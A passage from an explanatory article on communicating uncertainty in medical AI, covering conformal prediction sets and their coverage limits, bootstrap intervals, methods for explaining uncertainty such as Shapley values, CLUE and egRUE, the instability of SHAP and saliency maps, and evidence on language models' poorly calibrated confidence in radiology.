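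Kompa and colleagues recommend both methods as easy to add and good at detecting patients unlike the training data. However, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites benchmarks in which such methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence score of a single network. If that is right, a manufacturer could run five networks and learn little more than it could from the 0.92 already on the screen.

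Even with more computing, nobody can check an interval around one patient's risk, because nobody ever observes the risk itself. Clinicians can find out whether the man has sepsis, but that doesn't show whether his true risk was between 25 and 55%. They can check a list of possible diagnoses, though, by seeing whether it included the right one once the blood cultures and the rest of the work-up are back.

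### A list with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists, known as prediction sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version that takes only a few lines of code. The developer chooses an error rate, say 10%, and sets aside some patients with known diagnoses, here 99, whose data were not used to train the model.

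1. For each of the 99 patients, take the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A patient with sepsis whom the model put at 0.80 gets a score of 0.20. A patient without sepsis whom it also put at 0.80 gets a score of 0.80, because the model gave "no sepsis" only 0.20. High scores mark bad mistakes.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th. Say it is 0.70.
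3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose own score would be 0.70 or less. In other words, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Probability of sepsis | Probability of no sepsis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | {sepsis} |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | {sepsis, no sepsis} |
| 0.40 (the man with the fever) | 0.60 | {sepsis, no sepsis} |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | {no sepsis} |

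The method guarantees that the set will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Adding the new patient to the 99 gives 100 scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, his score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis meets the cut-off and enters the set.

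The guarantee holds even if the model is bad. But a bad model often gives the true diagnosis a low probability, so the cut-off has to be lower to include it, and the sets then include many wrong diagnoses too. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the guarantee would still hold but the sets would be useless.

### Who the 90% applies to

The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. If 5% of patients on a ward have sepsis, a device that always answers "no sepsis" is right for 95% of patients, so it exceeds the 90% target even though it misses every case of sepsis.

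Conformal prediction can give nearly the same result. Suppose five of the 99 calibration patients had sepsis and the model gave each of them a 2% chance of it. Their scores are 0.98, the worst of the 99, ranked 95th to 99th. The cut-off depends on the 90th score, which belongs to a patient without sepsis. The five failures don't affect it because the 10% allowance for error is large enough to include every patient with sepsis.

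Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this in real images. They trained networks to sort skin lesions into seven conditions and calibrated the sets on 500 images. The sets met the overall target, but coverage was above it for ordinary moles, the most harmless of the common findings, and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Coverage can also fall short for groups of patients. In the researchers' hypothetical example, 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black, and a 90% guarantee still holds with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for Black patients.

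The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only the calibration patients who had it. At least 90% of patients with sepsis should then get a set that includes "sepsis", and at least 90% of patients without it should get a set that includes "no sepsis". With a 10% error rate, each diagnosis needs at least nine calibration cases, according to *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025). With only eight, the cut-off would have to be the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe option is to include that diagnosis in every set.

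Nine or ten cases are still too few to rely on. With ten, the cut-off is the worst of the ten scores. If all ten come from the easiest 80% of sepsis patients, the real coverage will be below 80%. The chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 10.7%, the figure that *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives. On a ward where one patient in twenty has sepsis, collecting even ten cases takes about 200 patients. For a rare disease, or for each combination of disease, sex and skin colour, a hospital may never collect enough cases. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a developer with that much extra data might do better to train the model on it.

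Kompa and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can guarantee 90% coverage for an individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

### When there are only two answers

A prediction set is much less useful when there are only two possible answers than when there are several. If a model is choosing among seven skin conditions, a set of two or three shows a dermatologist which ones to distinguish. In the worked example, the set contains both answers whenever the sepsis probability is between 0.30 and 0.70, so it only labels the score as middling. A physician who can see the 40% could have done that herself, but calibration provides a principled way to choose where the range begins and ends.

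The band can also change with the model's accuracy. If the model had been more accurate and the 90th score had been 0.40, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set. A patient at 0.45 would then get an empty set, because neither answer reaches 0.60. A carelessly designed display could show a blank for such patients, even though the model is uncertain about them.

Separate cut-offs for each diagnosis can make a prediction look more certain than it is. If the set includes sepsis when its predicted probability is at least 8%, and "no sepsis" only when that probability is at most 20%, the man at 40% gets {sepsis} alone. Most readers would take that as a firm diagnosis, but if the tool is well calibrated, six in ten patients at 40% do not have sepsis. The 90% is the share of patients with sepsis whose set includes it, not the share of patients given {sepsis} who have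 it.

A coverage guarantee does not ensure that a device's single answers are accurate. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary devices, both of which reach 90% coverage. One gives a single correct answer to 80% of patients, both possible answers to 10%, and a single wrong answer to 10%. The other gives both answers to 90% and a single wrong answer to the rest, so it is wrong whenever it gives a single answer. Real models usually do better on their single answers than on the others, but the guarantee does not require this. Developers who want to guarantee the accuracy of single answers need different methods, which belong with the rules for withholding predictions. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the prediction sets became uninformative as the coverage target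 rose.

### When the hospital changes

The argument about the 100 scores holds only if the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients. Dataset shift breaks this assumption, and can do so even when patients with each diagnosis look the same as before. If a device's sets include the truth for 98% of patients without sepsis and 60% of patients with it, overall coverage is about 96% where 5% of patients have sepsis. In a unit where 35% have sepsis, coverage drops to about 85%, below the promised 90%. Separate cut-offs for each diagnosis would have prevented this failure, because they maintain the promised coverage within each group however the mix changes.

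The coverage guarantees don't apply when the patients or equipment differ from those used for calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics, where accuracy was 97.6%, then tested them on slides from two other clinics. Coverage fell below the target but recovered after they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics. Recalibration required the correct answer for each image, and every new site would need the same work.

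The most serious problem for a physician is that a prediction set such as {sepsis} looks the same on the screen before and after the guarantee fails, so it gives no warning of the failure. A separate check on the inputs can catch some of these cases. COMPOSER, for example, sets aside patients who match its stored examples poorly.

### Should a risk have an interval at all?

Statisticians disagree about whether a device that shows a risk should also show an interval around it. Riley and colleagues think that clinical prediction models should indicate how uncertain their estimates are, because a figure of 40% alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. They quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. A consultant had told the member's family about a "70% chance of survival". The member later wondered how reliable the figure was, and thought that an interval might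 have led to different treatment. In *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) similarly want users in radiology to know both a model's general accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. However, Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to recite intervals to every patient, since some will find them confusing or distressing.

Critics reply that a predicted risk already expresses uncertainty, and that adding a second layer may only complicate the conversation. Gerds and Kattan, who wrote a textbook on medical risk prediction, say that intervals around predicted probabilities have "limited usefulness", mainly because they are hard to interpret.

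Decision theory supports the critics more strongly than this. Suppose the man's risk is equally likely to be 25% or 55%. Out of 100 men in his position, about 40 will have sepsis, just as if each had a risk of 40%. If the physician has to choose now between giving and withholding antibiotics, the average is the only risk figure she needs.

In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy, but the average over all the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would not. Accounting for uncertainty changes his decision by changing the single estimate of his risk. A developer could do the averaging in advance and show him 4.7%, and he would not need to see an interval.

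The interval can affect whether to make the treatment decision now. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating the share of bootstrap estimates that falls on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60% fall below it and 40% above, that may be a reason to look for more information first. An interval is most like a warning when it is used this way.

The more serious objection is that the interval leaves out most of what could have changed the prediction. A bootstrap varies the sample of patients but usually keeps the same type of model, definitions of measurements and source hospital, all of which another competent team might have chosen differently. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices matter in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, they combined 33 ways of building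 the model, 6 ways of defining or completing the data, and 3 hospitals to train on, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, then used the resulting 59,400 models to predict the risk for the same 100 patients from Leuven.

The table shows the width of the range that held the middle 95% of estimates for a patient, averaged over the 100 patients. It also shows how often a model disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for specialist surgery.

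| Patients in each training sample | Range when only the sample varied | Range when everything varied | Disagreement, sample only | Disagreement, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a conventional interval would be about 4 points wide on average and look very reassuring, while the estimates from all the models spread over 39 points. For one patient, they covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Yet the average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so a hospital comparing the models by overall performance would often have had little reason to prefer one to another.

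The 39 points probably overstate the uncertainty in a carefully built model's prediction. Some of the 59,400 models were badly calibrated or had no clinical value when tested on the 100 patients, and a proper validation study would have excluded them. The larger training samples were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six predictors, and they think they have underestimated the full uncertainty. Even if the true figure were half as large, the conventional interval would be far too narrow.

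The researchers don't conclude that clinicians should stop using such models, since a model can improve decisions across a population even when another equally good model would give a particular patient a very different number. But they doubt that anyone can quantify all the uncertainty for that patient. One of them, Ewout Steyerberg, went further in a May talk, *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026), and called complete quantification impossible. One difficulty is that a patient belongs to many groups at once. The man in the emergency department belongs to the groups of patients who have a fever, who have low blood pressure and who have just had a seizure. Each group has its own rate of sepsis, and no rule determines which rate applies to him.

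Steyerberg also discusses a more intuitive way to express the part that can be measured, the effective sample size. It is the number of patients exactly like this one who would give an equally precise estimate. For a risk *p* with standard deviation *s*, it is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *s*².

For the two heart-disease patients, this comes to about 43 and about 10. "65%, based on the equivalent of ten patients like you" is easier to grasp than "35 to 95%" and harder to mistake for a complete account of the uncertainty. However, it still omits the sources of uncertainty that the bootstrap misses.

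A wide interval gives the physician good reason to be careful, but a narrow one, such as 39 to 41%, indicates only that the developers had plenty of data, and very little about whether another reasonable model would have agreed. A manufacturer that relied on intervals to meet its duty to warn would have to explain this difference, because the physician can't see it from the interval alone.

### When a language model states its own confidence

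A physician can ask a language model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text, and nothing about how the model produces it ensures that answers labeled "90% certain" are right nine times in ten. Developers have to check the model's calibration against known answers, as they would for a predicted risk.

Recent results are mostly discouraging. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating models that read medical images and text, cites a 2026 study of gastroenterology questions. According to that study's title, language models "poorly report self-confidence" across generations, sizes and types. If so, a hospital can't solve the problem just by buying a newer or larger model.

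The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports how 16 models did on the 200 cases of RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For each case, a model had to name a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Fully confident answers therefore gain points on average only if more than half of them are correct.

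Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists, but it did not lead on the score, which also counts confidence. Several of the top commercial models made many misdiagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high reported confidence.

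These figures come from a news report of the lab's own summary, published before any full scientific paper. The score also combines diagnostic skill with how well the model rates its own confidence, so a model could score below the radiologists because it is worse at diagnosis. The confident misdiagnoses are better evidence of whether physicians can trust the confidence rating, because in those cases it would not have warned them of the error.

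A developer could still use a language model's ratings of its own confidence, because conformal prediction accepts any score. For patients like those in the calibration set, the resulting lists would contain the true diagnosis at the promised rate. But if the model's ratings are about as high when it is wrong as when it is right, the lists will have to be long. When there are only two possible answers, such as sepsis and no sepsis, most lists would include both.

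## Can a device explain why it is uncertain?

An interval of 25 to 55% shows the physician that the man's estimated risk is unstable, but not why. The model may have learned from few patients with such low blood pressure, or the laboratory result that would resolve the uncertainty may be missing. If the device could identify the cause, she would know which measurement to repeat or which test to order. Several methods are designed to do this, and many adapt techniques that developers first used to explain predictions.

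### Dividing a risk between two measurements

Suppose a simple sepsis tool uses only lactate and blood pressure. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the tool knows about the man | Estimated risk | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measurement | 10% (the average patient) | 30 points |
| Blood pressure only | 15% | 26 points |
| Lactate only | 25% | 20 points |
| Both | 40% | 12 points |

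The man's risk is 30 points above average. Lactate's share of that depends on the order in which the tool receives his lactate and blood pressure results. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 25%, or 15 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 15% to 40%, or 25 points. The Shapley value is the average over all the possible orders, so lactate gets 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets the remaining 10 points.

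The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Most developers apply it using SHAP, a family of software tools. A display that reads "Lactate raised the risk most" is often based on this kind of calculation.

The result depends on choices that the display doesn't show. Lactate alone adds 15 points and blood pressure alone adds 5, so 10 of the 30 points appear only when the tool has both. The Shapley value splits those 10 points equally. A variant, the proportional Shapley value, splits them in the ratio 15 to 5, which gives lactate 22.5 points and blood pressure 7.5. The result also depends on whom the patient is compared with. The table compares the man with the average patient, while *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with the values expected in an average healthy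 person. A lactate level that is unremarkable for an emergency department could get a large credit when compared with that of a healthy person.

### Dividing the width of the interval

The same steps work for the last column of the table. Lactate narrows the interval by 10 points if it comes first (30 to 20) and by 14 if it comes second (26 to 12), an average of 12. Blood pressure narrows it by 4 points if it comes first (30 to 26) and by 8 if it comes second (20 to 12), an average of 6. If the physician had neither result, lactate would be the test to order first.

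Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, apply this calculation to conformal prediction intervals, ranges built to contain a numerical outcome at a chosen rate. They train a separate model for every combination of features. Two features need four models, but 20 would need more than a million, so they also give a method that samples some of the possible orders. The calculation is useful only when the width of the interval varies between patients. The simplest conformal intervals have the same width for every patient, so dividing that width would give every patient the same explanation.

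A measurement can also widen the interval. If the man's blood pressure were so low that the developers had hardly any patients like him, the interval might be 34 points wide with blood pressure alone and 18 with both results. Lactate would then narrow it by 13 points and blood pressure would widen it by 1, a net narrowing of 12 points. A display that converted these into percentages would show that lactate contributed 108% of the narrowing, which few clinicians would know how to interpret.

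A more basic problem with using this calculation to choose a test is that it requires the man's actual lactate, which nobody knows before the test. The tool has to average over the results he might plausibly get. A sepsis tool in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) does this. When its uncertainty passes a threshold, it recommends the missing laboratory test that is expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. In a simulation, it performed nearly as well with 9.6% of the laboratory results, chosen this way, as with all of them.

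That tool ranks tests by how much each would add now, which is also a better guide to the next test than a Shapley value. The two rankings always agree when there are two features, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose test A narrows the interval by 5 points whatever else is known. Test B alone narrows it by 4 points and test C alone by none, but together B and C narrow it by 14. The Shapley values are 5 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, yet a physician who can order only one test should order A. The ranking does not matter if she would treat the patient at every value in the interval.

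### The smallest change that would make the model certain

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) describes Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that searches for the smallest change to an input that would make the model certain, while keeping the input realistic. For the man with the fever, the search might find that the model would be certain if his lactate were normal and everything else stayed about the same. The display would then mark lactate as the source of the doubt.

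To keep the input realistic, CLUE needs a second model that has learned what real cases look like. This model compresses a patient's data into a short code, and it can turn any nearby code back into a plausible patient. The software starts from the man's own code and adjusts it step by step to make the following sum as small as possible:

uncertainty of the prediction + distance from the original patient.

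The first term pushes the search towards patients for whom the model's uncertainty is low, and the second term keeps it close to the man. Without the second model, a search can end at an impossible input, such as a loan applicant aged −10.

Antorán and colleagues propose using CLUE for predictions with high uncertainty and ordinary explanations for the rest. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on chance in training, such as the network's random starting settings, and an ordinary explanation of that prediction would depend on it too.

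Researchers tested CLUE on graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four versions of a survey. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about. The student then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, about 62% when another person had chosen it or the researchers had picked it at random, and 53% when it came from a simpler mathematical method. This is good evidence that CLUE helps people with technical training anticipate where a model will be unsure. But the cases concerned law school admission tests and criminal reoffending, and nobody made a clinical decision.

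The search can also end in different places. *δ-CLUE* (2021) points out that a single input can have various such explanations, and it deliberately generates a diverse set. A data scientist might welcome this more than an emergency physician who reads first that lactate is the problem and then that it is the breathing rate. The second model can also introduce errors. When Antorán and colleagues used one with too little capacity, CLUE marked features that this model could not reproduce, whether or not they had made the prediction uncertain.

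### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, return to the Shapley calculation but divide the entropy of the prediction. (This is not the Watson of the ImmunoScore study.) Entropy measures how close a prediction is to an even bet. For a risk *p* it is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

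which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the model is sure either way.

In a simple example, one input sets the average outcome and another sets how widely outcomes scatter around that average. An ordinary Shapley explanation gives the second input no credit because it never changes the prediction, even though it determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. The second input does get credit when the explanation divides the uncertainty, rather than the prediction, among the inputs.

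Applied to the risks in the invented table, the method gives an entropy of 0.47 bits for the average patient's 10% and 0.97 bits for the man's 40%. Lactate accounts for 0.35 bits of the 0.50-bit increase, and blood pressure for 0.15. So lactate made the prediction much less certain, although it also did the most to narrow the interval. It moved his risk closer to 50% and made the estimate of that risk more precise. A display that reads "Main source of uncertainty: lactate" could mean that the physician should repeat the test, or that the test has already provided the information it can and she now has to decide.

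Researchers can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by using an ensemble of models. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions measures the aleatoric part. The rest of the total entropy comes from disagreement between the models and measures the epistemic part. A device would have to show which part it was explaining.

Watson and colleagues added a small amount of noise to one randomly chosen feature in each of four public datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes. Their method gave the altered features large attributions, which suggests that it could help a hospital find a miscalibrated analyser or a change in how staff record a value. In a simulation with half of the data missing, the method ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.682. That is better than chance, but a clinician who used the ranking to choose a test would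 often choose the wrong one.

### How egRUE works

egRUE, which Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, designed for medical use, produces the uncertainty score and its explanation together. Like many networks, theirs first compresses the patient's data and then predicts from the compressed version. The researchers add a decoder that tries to rebuild the original data from it. Both parts learn from the same patients, so the researchers expect the decoder to do badly on the unfamiliar patients for whom the prediction is also likely to be wrong.

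The score takes three steps:

1. For each feature, measure the difference between the real value and the rebuilt one.
2. Multiply it by the feature's share of importance to the prediction. These shares add up to 1.
3. Add up the results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the decoder's estimate of the man's lactate is off by 0.6 on a standardised scale and its estimate of his temperature by 0.9, and that lactate has 70% of the importance and temperature 10%. Multiplying each error by its importance, we find that lactate contributes 0.42 to the score and temperature only 0.09. A badly rebuilt feature matters little if the prediction hardly depends on it.

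Wang and colleagues give the example of a 71-year-old man whom a model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the feature "Smoker: yes". An oncologist responded that a yes or no was not enough and that they needed to know how much he smoked. An explanation of uncertainty should turn a vague doubt into a question that someone can put to the patient, as happened here. But the oncologist supplied most of the insight, because the calculation established only that the decoder reconstructed this feature badly and that the prediction relied on it.

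The researchers tested egRUE on lung and colorectal cancer records from Singapore, retinal scans, and images of blood cells. They measured how well its score separated wrong predictions from right ones, and the AUC ranged from 0.786 for the retinal scans to 0.930 for the blood cells. egRUE matched or beat every rival method on all four datasets. On the cancer records, though, it did little or no better than entropy, which is calculated from the predicted probability alone (0.835 against 0.814 for lung cancer, and 0.812 for both methods for colorectal cancer).

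egRUE's clearest advantage was in recognising unfamiliar images. It separated the original retinal scans from scans of the same conditions in another dataset with an AUC of 0.961, while the best rival reached 0.742. The researchers had also added images from other datasets to their image tests, which favours a method that detects unfamiliarity. By the same logic, egRUE can give a low score to a perfectly typical patient whose risk is 50%, because the decoder has no trouble rebuilding his data.

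To test the explanations, the researchers removed the features that egRUE marked as uncertain and retrained the model. On the colorectal data, this model generally did better than one retrained after removing features chosen by reconstruction error alone. The researchers also prove that the score limits how large the prediction error can be, but the proof assumes that every layer of the network is linear and invertible. Such a network would be little more than a single linear equation, so the proof gives hospitals no guarantee.

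### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues then showed nine images of blood cells to five medical experts. The model had classified three cells correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty, and three wrongly with low uncertainty. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and the uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation, a map of the image regions that contributed to the uncertainty, and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

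With the uncertainty score alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that a score is not enough to prevent over-reliance. However, half of the 30 responses were about cells with a low score, so an expert who trusted the score would have agreed with the wrong prediction. The total of 12 doesn't show how often the experts ignored a warning and how often they received none.

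When the score was right, the explanations mostly raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low, and in four of those 15 responses the expert became more confident in a wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. This is the most worrying result in the study, although Wang and colleagues present it as a partial defence of the method. The experts saw that the device was uncertain about the same parts of the cell as they were, and they took this as a reason to trust its answer.

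A study with five experts can't settle much. Even if the 30 responses were independent, 12 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and they were not independent, because the same five people judged the same six cells. Every expert saw the explanation second, so some may have changed their minds just because they looked at the cell again. A control group given a second look without an explanation would have shown how many. The study also left out predictions that were correct but uncertain, where an explanation of uncertainty could cause under-reliance by giving a clinician a persuasive reason to reject a good answer. Larger studies have tested explanations of predictions on clinicians, but not this kind of explanation.

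### When the reasons change and the patient doesn't

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that an explanation such as "Lactate raised the risk most" often changes when the software is rerun on the same case, which a physician would probably not expect. They ran the same SHAP software repeatedly on the same model and case. The prediction stayed the same, but the top-ranked features changed, sometimes including the first, even when the prediction was high-confidence. The explanations vary because the software usually examines a random selection of the possible combinations of features. A manufacturer could fix the random numbers so that the screen never changed, but this would only hide the variation from the physician.

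Explanations of uncertainty can be just as unstable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) explained each model in an ensemble separately and treated a feature as a source of uncertainty if its contribution varied a lot between models. The researchers then repeated the calculation on the same inputs with different random numbers and measured the correlation between the feature rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

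| Method of explanation | Correlation between repeated rankings |
|---|---|
| SHAP (by sampling) | 0.01 or less |
| LIME (also by sampling) | about 0.12 |
| Three methods that don't rely on sampling | 0.96 or more |

These figures come from data on wine quality with 11 features. The researchers had expected sampling methods to do badly, because the mathematics behind this type of explanation doesn't hold for them. A developer can avoid the worst of the problem by choosing another method, but a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. In a second test, Schiller and colleagues made one feature at a time abnormal and checked whether it rose in the ranking of sources of uncertainty. On average, it fell with SHAP and LIME. With images of handwritten digits, the altered regions fell in the ranking under every method they tried, including the repeatable ones.

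Retraining a model can also change the reasons it gives. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares the models in an ensemble built on data from Framingham, a long-running heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces part of this variation to how developers train gradient-boosted models, which consist of many small decision trees added one after another. When two measurements carry much the same information, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Equally good models can therefore give different reasons for a patient's prediction, as well as different risk estimates.

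Even with a single model, similar people can get opposite explanations. In an example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), age counts in favour of the outcome for some people and against it for others of the same or nearly the same age. The paper recommends looking at many of these explanation values together, as a data scientist can, but this isn't possible for a physician with one patient.

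### Heat maps that mark the wrong place

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the regions that contributed most to the prediction. It might expose a mistake such as the skin-cancer model's response to surgical ink.

The evidence that saliency maps are reliable has been poor for some time. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight common techniques on chest X-rays and found that each failed at least one test. The tests covered how accurately the maps located abnormalities, whether they were repeatable and reproducible, and whether they changed when the researchers scrambled the model.

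In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, the hottest point of a saliency map made with Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, fell inside the abnormality for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the abnormality 88.8% of the time.

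A misplaced map might still be useful if it meant that the prediction was probably wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false. To test whether the maps could help detect these errors, the researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. They could rule out a gain in AUC of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps left a slightly higher proportion of false findings than keeping them all.

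For one of the networks, concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule that the developers had fitted at the original hospital made the detector worse in Hanoi. A radiologist who learned at one hospital what a trustworthy map looks like could be misled at another.

The measure was crude, because a map can be concentrated on the chest and still mark the wrong part of the lung, and a radiologist might notice what the measure missed. The maps did reflect what the networks had learned, since they changed completely when the researchers scrambled the networks' last layers, but they didn't show which predictions were wrong. This is probably the most damaging evidence for a manufacturer who hopes that a heat map will count as a warning, because the number the device already had was a better warning.

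### Important to the model, but not a cause

"Lactate raised the risk" describes the model's calculation, though it sounds like a statement about the man's illness. If physicians at the training hospital measured lactate mainly in patients they already suspected of having sepsis, a model could learn that having a lactate result, whatever its value, predicts sepsis. The explanation would correctly name lactate, but a physician would read it as a sign of poor circulation when it partly reflected a colleague's suspicion of sepsis.

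An explanation of uncertainty can lead to the same mistake. In this example, ordering the test might narrow the interval because the model treats the order itself as evidence. CLUE's suggestions are also easy to misread, because Antorán and colleagues make no causal assumptions. "Certain if lactate were normal" doesn't mean that lowering the lactate would make the man safer or the diagnosis clearer. It would be more sensible to check whether the measurement was correct.

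The size of an attribution is not a reliable guide to importance either. Watson and colleagues cite work showing that an important feature can have a small Shapley value and an unimportant feature can have a large one. A single feature can also both drive a prediction and make it uncertain. A lactate of 15, far higher than most patients ever reach, would sharply raise the man's predicted risk, but the model would have trained on very few patients like him. If a display used one list of "important features" to explain both the prediction and its uncertainty, the physician could not tell which of the two a feature was meant to explain.

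### Putting an interval on the explanation

If explanations vary, a device could show by how much. This takes little extra work with the bootstrap from the previous section, because the developer already has 1,000 versions of the model. The software can calculate lactate's contribution in each one and report the range. Instead of "lactate: 20 points", the screen might show (again with invented figures) "lactate: 20 points (8 to 31)" and "blood pressure: 10 points (−3 to 22)". The second range includes zero, so the physician shouldn't assume that blood pressure raised the risk at all.

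The overlap between the two ranges doesn't settle whether lactate ranks first. The contributions come from the same models, so the better test is to count the models in which lactate contributes more than blood pressure. If it does so in 970 of 1,000 models, the ranking is solid despite the overlap, but if it does so in only 600, the device shouldn't name a main reason.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) takes a similar approach for models built from decision trees. For each case, it separates the features whose importance holds up under a given amount of uncertainty from those whose importance does not. It also compares its intervals with the variation from retraining the model on bootstrap samples. *φ-Table* (2025) lists Bayesian and bootstrap alternatives, and presents its own explanations like a regression table, with standard errors and p-values.

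Some of the other methods do not address the physician's question. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for a feature's average importance across a population, which its authors say nobody had provided before. Watson and colleagues use conformal prediction to put a range around a feature's Shapley values with guaranteed coverage, but the range is the same for every patient. Both methods could help a developer decide which features to keep, but they don't show whether lactate was the main reason for this man's 40%.

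Like the interval on the risk, a bootstrap interval on an explanation misses some sources of uncertainty, such as differences between hospitals. It would also be the fourth item on the screen, after the risk, its interval and the explanation. The developer could instead use these intervals without displaying them, naming a feature only when nearly all the models agree on it and otherwise showing "no single main reason".

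## Do clinicians decide better when they see the model's uncertainty?

Clinicians often want to know how uncertain a device is, and nearly all of those in the CORONET study did. Showing the uncertainty helps patients only if clinicians read the display correctly and then rely on the device less when it is wrong than when it is right. Many studies measure only whether people understand or like a display, not whether it changes when they rely on the device.

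### Reading the peak instead of the width

Hospital staff can misread an interval even when the screen explains how to read it. For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that forecasts how much nursing care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. A dark line shows the most likely value, and a lighter band around it shows the 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual figure 95% of the time. A wider band means that day's forecast is less certain.

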